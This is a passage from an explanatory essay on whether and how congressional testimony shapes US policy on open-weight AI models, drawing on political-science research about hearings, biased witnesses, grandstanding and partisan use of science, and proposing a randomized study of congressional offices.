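These interests are a reason to check a company's claims, but they don't make the claims false. Amodei is right that a developer can't recall published weights, and the signatories of the July letter, who opposed restrictions, conceded this. They also had a good example, Hugging Face, for their claim that defenders sometimes need open models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who advised the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", an argument that doesn't depend on Nvidia's sales.

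A company's commercial interest matters more when only the company can see the evidence, as with Anthropic's count of fraudulent accounts, or when it uses a true claim to justify a policy that would help its business. For example, nobody can recall model weights once they are released, but that is not enough to justify banning Chinese models. Similarly, defenders' need for open models does not mean that developers should be able to publish them without testing.

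## What research shows about the influence of testimony

A legislator can learn from a witness whose employer has money at stake, but only to the extent that the witness would have said something different if the facts had been different. Political scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly through hearings on older subjects such as banking and nuclear waste. None of the studies below is about open-weight models, but they help explain how testimony could influence policy on them and why that influence is hard to prove.

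### Why a legislature pays for hearings

Hearings may be worth the time they take from members and staff even if committee members rarely change their minds. Diermeier and Feddersen (1998), in *Information and Congressional Hearings*, suggest that hearings may inform the members of the full chamber who will vote on a bill but do not sit on the committee.

In their model, even a committee with extreme views can pass useful information to the full chamber, provided that hearings reveal something about the facts and take up the committee's time or other resources. Suppose a committee wants to ban the release of a certain AI model whether or not it is dangerous, while the full chamber would support a ban only if it were. The committee's staff privately find out whether it is. If the AI model is safe, a hearing will probably reveal this and waste the committee's time. If it is dangerous, a hearing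 will probably win votes for the ban. The committee is therefore more likely to hold a hearing when the AI model is dangerous, so a member who reads none of the testimony can still learn something from the committee's decision to hold one. If hearings took no time or resources, the committee might hold one every time, hoping that the testimony would make even a safe AI model seem dangerous.

By this reasoning, Senator Blumenthal's 2023 hearings could have been useful even though he already wanted an oversight body, because 99 other senators might have learned from them. But the model only shows what rational legislators would do under certain assumptions, and a hearing that takes little effort sends a weak signal. The House Energy and Commerce subcommittee covered ten bills in one afternoon in June 2026, so other members could infer little from the open-model bill being on the agenda.

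Chairs can also use hearings for show. *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings* adds this to the theory by treating an invitation to an advocate as posturing. The choice of witnesses then depends partly on how much committee members disagree, how much they gain from posturing and how much control the chair has over the witness list.

### A worked example with biased witnesses

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 40 percent chance that releasing a model's weights would be dangerous, and a witness testifies that it would be safe. If the witness would have said this whether or not it was true, the legislator has learned nothing about the danger from the testimony and should still put the chance at 40 percent.

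Now suppose a different witness says "safe" 90 percent of the time when a release is safe and 30 percent of the time when it is dangerous. Out of 100 such releases, 60 would be safe and 40 dangerous. He would say "safe" about 54 of the 60 safe ones and 12 of the 40 dangerous ones, or 66 in all. Only 12 of those 66 are dangerous, so after hearing him say "safe" the legislator should lower her estimate to 18 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

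P(dangerous, given "safe") = (0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.12 / 0.66 ≈ 0.18

If he says "dangerous" instead, her estimate should rise to 82 percent.

The table adds a third witness, who works for the developer. He would like to say "safe" every time, but half the time he admits a danger because he fears being caught.

| Witness | Says "safe" when it is safe | Says "safe" when it is dangerous | Estimated danger after "safe" | Estimated danger after "dangerous" |
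|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "safe" | 100% | 100% | 40% | Never says it |
| Fallible expert | 90% | 30% | 18% | 82% |
| Employee who fears exposure | 100% | 50% | 25% | 100% |

A company employee's testimony is biased but still informative, and it is most convincing when it goes against the employer's interest. Sam Altman's support for licensing in 2023 seemed to go against OpenAI's interest, since the company would have needed a license. But legislators had less reason to be persuaded if they thought licensing would hurt OpenAI's smaller rivals more.

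*The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion* (Nyhan 2010) summarizes a formal model built by the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins. In the model, a speaker who shares none of the listener's interests can still persuade under certain conditions if someone may verify the claims and punish lies. Those safeguards are often missing from testimony on open-weight models. A committee can check a published benchmark score, but it can't check a forecast about models two years away, and a witness whose forecast turns out wrong hasn't necessarily lied.

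Testimony can also inform legislators without changing their votes. Suppose the legislator will vote to restrict the release if she thinks the probability of danger is at least 50 percent. At 40 percent she would vote against restriction, and the expert changes her vote only if he says "dangerous", which he does 34 percent of the time. A more cautious colleague with a threshold of 15 percent would vote to restrict whatever the expert said, because even 18 percent is above that threshold. A researcher who counted only changed votes would miss much of what both legislators learned.

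If a second, equally reliable expert independently said "safe," the estimate would fall from 18 percent to 7 percent. It should stay at 18 percent if the second expert had only read the first one's report. Kyle Chan's testimony about Airbnb's use of Qwen, for example, was not independent of the company's own account.

### What legislators and the public report

Most legislators seem to think testimony affects them without changing their votes. Brown School's *Legislative Decision-Making can be Influenced by Testimony* describes a 2012 survey of 862 US state legislators, in which only 6 percent said testimony changed their vote. Most said it made them more aware of issues or encouraged them to do something, such as further research. They valued knowledgeable, credible and unbiased witnesses most. However, legislators may not know what changed their minds, and few would admit to preferring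 biased witnesses.

A hearing could also influence Congress indirectly, by changing public opinion. Nyhan tested whether people find a claim more convincing when they hear that someone made it in testimony. In one study, a national telephone survey, 514 people heard arguments about four issues, including private Social Security accounts and withdrawal from Iraq. He randomly varied whether an argument came from a press release or from testimony to Congress. The source had little effect on opinions, and his three other studies, which included court testimony, mostly gave the same result.

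The experiments suggest that a weak argument about open weights gains little public credibility from being made at a congressional hearing. They do not show that testimony fails to persuade legislators, because the respondents were members of the public who heard only a sentence or two, with no cross-examination.

### Burstein on advocacy and enactment

*Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals* takes a stratified random sample of proposals from the 1989–1990 Congress and measures support for each by its sponsors and cosponsors. The sample includes proposals that failed. Studies of famous laws leave these out, which makes them a poor guide to why proposals succeed. The paper's approach also lets researchers study what helps a proposal gain support long before a vote.

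In *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress* (2014), the sociologist Paul Burstein studied a random sample of proposals and found that advocacy had "virtually no impact" on policy change. But this result covered only advocacy reported in print. In the chapter "Advocacy, Information, and Policy Innovation", he treats hearings separately, because members ask for the information and can question the people who supply it.

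The result for advocacy in general therefore may not apply to testimony. It does make the 270 signatures on Nvidia's July letter look less impressive, since an open letter is the kind of public advocacy that had so little effect. Even if bills with good testimony were much more likely to be enacted, the testimony might not be the cause, because bills that are likely to pass may attract better witnesses.

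### How members use their time

Members sometimes use hearings to make political speeches rather than to get information. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand*, Park (2021) measured how often they do this, using about a million statements by members at 12,820 House hearings from 1997 to 2016. She defined grandstanding as praising or denouncing someone, taking a position on a policy, or asking a question meant to embarrass a witness. Online workers who had passed a test compared random pairs of paragraphs and chose the one that sounded more like grandstanding. Park trained a set of statistical models on 2,700 of these paragraphs and used them to score every statement from 0 to 100. On 300 held-back paragraphs, the models' scores correlated at 0.70 with scores based on the workers' choices.

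Members grandstanded more when they had less power to pass laws. The same member's grandstanding score was 0.6 points higher in the minority than in the majority when the president's party did not control the House. The difference was about 1.3 points when one party controlled both the House and the presidency. These effects are modest, at about a seventh and a third, respectively, of the typical variation in one member's average score between Congresses. Statements by chairs scored more than four points lower than those by other members.

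If the pattern still holds, House Democrats had the strongest incentive to grandstand in 2025 and 2026, when Republicans controlled Congress and the White House. At a June 2026 hearing on AI security, Representative Seth Magaziner attacked the Trump administration's chip sales. This fits the pattern, but a single example is weak evidence.

Park (2023), in *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, found that members who grandstanded more than usual did slightly better at the next election. Each extra point on a member's grandstanding score was associated with 0.07 percentage points more of the vote, so a typical change in the score would correspond to about 0.3 percentage points. She calls the result correlational, because something else could have changed both a member's speeches and the vote. Donations from political action committees were not associated with grandstanding, but they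 rose with a member's effectiveness at passing bills.

Park's score is of limited use for studying influence because it counts taking a position as grandstanding, even if the member formed that position by listening to the witness. When Mark Warner challenged Yann LeCun by comparing open AI with early social media, he might have received a high score even though he was responding to LeCun's argument. The score also compares statements with each other, so it cannot measure what share of hearing time members waste.

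Other research suggests that grandstanding and learning can happen together. In *Information and Confrontation in Legislative Oversight*, Eldes, Fong and Lowande had congressional staff judge exchanges between members and witnesses. Members of the president's party were less confrontational than members of the other party, but their exchanges revealed no more or less information.

*Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (Lewallen, Park and Theriault, 2024) reports more grandstanding at hearings about problems than at hearings about solutions or how to implement them. A hearing on the threat from DeepSeek should therefore produce more grandstanding than one on the wording of a bill. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) studied nearly 22,000 hearings from 1971 to 2010 and found that the quality of the information committees gathered had fallen quickly on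 some issues and much less on others. AI policy barely existed as an issue then, so the study can't show how the quality of information at AI hearings has changed.

### The two parties cite different research

Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, found that the two parties rarely rely on the same studies. A witness may therefore struggle to persuade both with the same evidence. The researchers searched for references to scientific papers in 49,345 congressional committee documents (reports since 1995 and hearing records since 2001) and 191,118 publications from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning.

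Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. When a committee switched from Republican to Democratic control, it cited an average of 196 more papers in the next two-year Congress. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones, a larger gap than the one between committees.

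Only 5 to 6 percent of the cited papers appeared in both parties' documents, compared with the 12 to 13 percent expected if party made no difference. Many papers were cited in only one document, so they could not have been shared. But even among papers with at least two citations in congressional documents, both parties had cited 31 percent, against an expected 59 percent. The gap remained when the two sides were writing about the same policy. In one pair of think-tank papers on the minimum wage, only one of the 62 studies cited appeared in both.

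These figures describe citations, which may not have affected anyone's decision. Hearing records also include witnesses' prepared statements, so many of the citations may come from witnesses rather than members or staff. Part of the party gap may reflect whom the chair invites, because the gap was widest in hearing records and other meeting documents. However, the researchers' preliminary analysis found that Republicans did not rely more on witnesses who worked outside universities and research organizations.

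Trust is another possible explanation. In the same team's survey of about 3,500 people in and around government, such as congressional staff and lobbyists, 96 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans at least partially trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge.

Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that the two parties were particularly unlikely to cite the same computer science papers. They did so only 20 to 25 percent as often as chance would predict, compared with about half as often for economics. Most of the computer science papers were unrelated to open weights, and the data end before the first hearings on open-weight models. Still, a witness who cites a careful experiment on fine-tuning cannot count on both parties to use it.

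Much of the research that governments use reaches them through think tanks, according to *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (2026). Think tanks could help a technical finding reach busy staff, but they would probably present it in a way that suits one party.

### Experiments with officials

The best way to test whether information changes officials' positions is to give it to some of them at random and compare them with the rest. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*, ran such a test in an American state legislature. Working for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, he briefed about 75 legislators in person, each on four randomly chosen bills out of 16 pending. He could then compare each legislator's positions on those four bills with their positions on the other 12, which removes much of the effect of party and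 personality.

His results support a fairly optimistic view of legislators. The main lesson of *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, a Niskanen Center interview about the research, is that lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues and change position when those colleagues do. A witness who persuades one respected member might therefore influence several others.

But the legislators were briefed privately by someone working for their own caucus, without the opposing witnesses and cameras of a hearing. State legislators also tend to have fewer staff than members of Congress, so the briefing may have told them more that they didn't already know. The experiment shows that information can influence legislators under good conditions, but a five-minute exchange about open weights at a hearing would probably have less effect.

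Results from other countries require even more caution. The economist Jonas Hjort and colleagues told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities became about 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. A mayor can adopt an inexpensive, uncontroversial policy almost alone, but a member of Congress who becomes convinced that open models need testing must still persuade a committee and two chambers while companies lobby on both sides. The Brazilian result is good evidence that politicians can learn from research, but it can't be used to estimate the effect of testimony in Congress.

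### Tracing testimony by computer

Comparing testimony with bill text by hand, as with H.R. 10152, is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Using Ideas As My Maps* (Lerner, 2017) used software to find similar passages in hearings and four major financial laws, including the Dodd-Frank Act, which followed the 2008 financial crisis. Software can cover far more text than a human reader, but it is no better at ruling out the possibility that the testimony and the law drew on the same source.

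Bosley, Esterling and Park (2026), in *From Debate to Statute*, used a language model to look for shared ideas as well as shared words. They tested the method on a 2017 nuclear waste bill, H.R. 3053, in three steps:

1. Software compared the introduced bill with the version the committee reported, and the language model grouped the differences into nine policy or wording changes.
2. The model matched these changes with 112 speeches from a September 2017 hearing. Of 1,008 possible pairs of a speech and a change, it judged 96 relevant.
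3. It scored each relevant pair from 0 to 3 on how early the speaker raised the idea, how much the speech added and how closely it matched the change. Fourteen pairs scored at least 2 on all three.

The relevant speeches all matched technical changes, such as conditions for storing waste at a temporary site, rather than the reorganized headings or deleted symbolic statements. Witnesses seemed to influence the bill's framing of problems more often than its exact wording. Bosley and colleagues conclude that these findings support the view of hearings as places where members learn and deliberate.

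The timing raises serious doubt about that conclusion. The House Energy and Commerce Committee had approved an amended version of the bill on June 28, 2017, three months before the hearing. A committee normally reports the text it approved, and if it did so here, the September testimony can't have caused the changes. Bosley and colleagues also name two different subcommittees as the host of the hearing. The 14 high-scoring pairs may therefore show how easily a language model gives high scores when there was no influence.

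The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept and recommend comparing the model's scores with human judgments before using the method widely. The method costs less than 10 cents for each hearing and bill, which makes it cheap enough to try on many bills.

### Why influence is hard to prove

The influence of testimony is hard to measure, partly because committees choose their witnesses. Suppose ten committee chairs favor open release and ten oppose it. Each invites witnesses who agree, then writes the bill he or she had already planned. All 20 bills would match the testimony, although the testimony had no effect. Testimony can also look less influential than it is if a chair invites one critic for balance and ignores her.

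Witness selection also changes as an issue gets older. In a draft paper on academics in congressional hearings, Dye predicts that committees will rely on them most when an issue is new, because think tanks and similar groups have not yet produced their own analysis. The hearings on open models fit this prediction, since the professors testified at the earlier ones. But members' views are probably also less settled when an issue is new, so a researcher could easily credit the professors with changes of mind that happened because members were still undecided.

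Members of Congress often take a position before a hearing, as Representative Gabe Evans did on open models and Senator Ted Cruz did on the AI diffusion rule. A researcher who knows only a member's position after the hearing can't tell whether the hearing changed it. Even if the position did change, the cause may have been something else that happened in the same weeks, such as the release of a new Chinese model.

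Most bills fail whatever witnesses say about them, so enactment is an insensitive measure of testimony's influence. Suppose 3 percent of bills normally become law, and good testimony raises this to 4 percent. That would be a large effect, but a researcher would need about 5,300 bills with good testimony and as many without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. Congress has considered far fewer bills on open models.

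### A study for open-weight policy

A useful study would measure changes smaller than the passage of a law and randomly choose which congressional offices receive information about testimony. Congress is unlikely to let researchers choose its witnesses, but some offices might accept briefings on what witnesses have said.

Suppose 100 congressional offices took part. The researchers could pick 12 disputed questions on which members are unlikely to have firm views yet, such as whether an American company's fine-tuned version of Qwen should count as an American model, or whether examiners should strip a model's safeguards before testing it. Each office would receive a summary of the testimony on four of the questions, chosen at random. Staff would answer all 12 questions before reading it, a week later and again before a markup.

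This would produce 400 answers with a briefing and 800 without one at each stage. If 30 percent of staff would otherwise favor a proposal, the study could probably detect a rise of about 8 percentage points. The real figure would depend on how similar answers from the same office were and how much staff talked to other offices, which Zelizer's finding about cues suggests they would do. The researchers could measure this by leaving some groups of closely connected offices without any briefing on a question.

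A second random assignment could test the theory of biased witnesses. In 2023 both Altman, whose company sells a chatbot, and Stuart Russell, a professor who does not sell one, asked for licensing. Researchers could send the argument for licensing to some offices under Altman's name and to others under Russell's without deceiving anyone. If staff discount arguments from people with commercial interests, as the theory predicts, the argument should have a different effect under each name, at least among staff who know what Altman's company sells.

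The researchers would also need to track what the offices did, since an office can change its answer on a questionnaire without acting any differently. They could record amendments, cosponsorships and questions for the record, and compare each version of a bill with a list of witnesses' requests drawn up in advance. Coders should not know which version came first. The researchers should also compare the bills with testimony given after the text was final, to learn how often matches arise by chance. Judging by the nuclear waste bill, chance matches could be common.

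*CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024) already provides some of the data, with transcripts of 32,435 congressional hearings and the names of those who wrote the prepared statements. But it ends in January 2024, before DeepSeek released R1 and before most of the hearings on Chinese models. It also has no Energy and Commerce transcripts for 2021 and 2022, and only a few for 2023. Researchers would have to add the later hearings and persuade congressional offices to share unpublished drafts, which would probably be harder than persuading them to accept a briefing.
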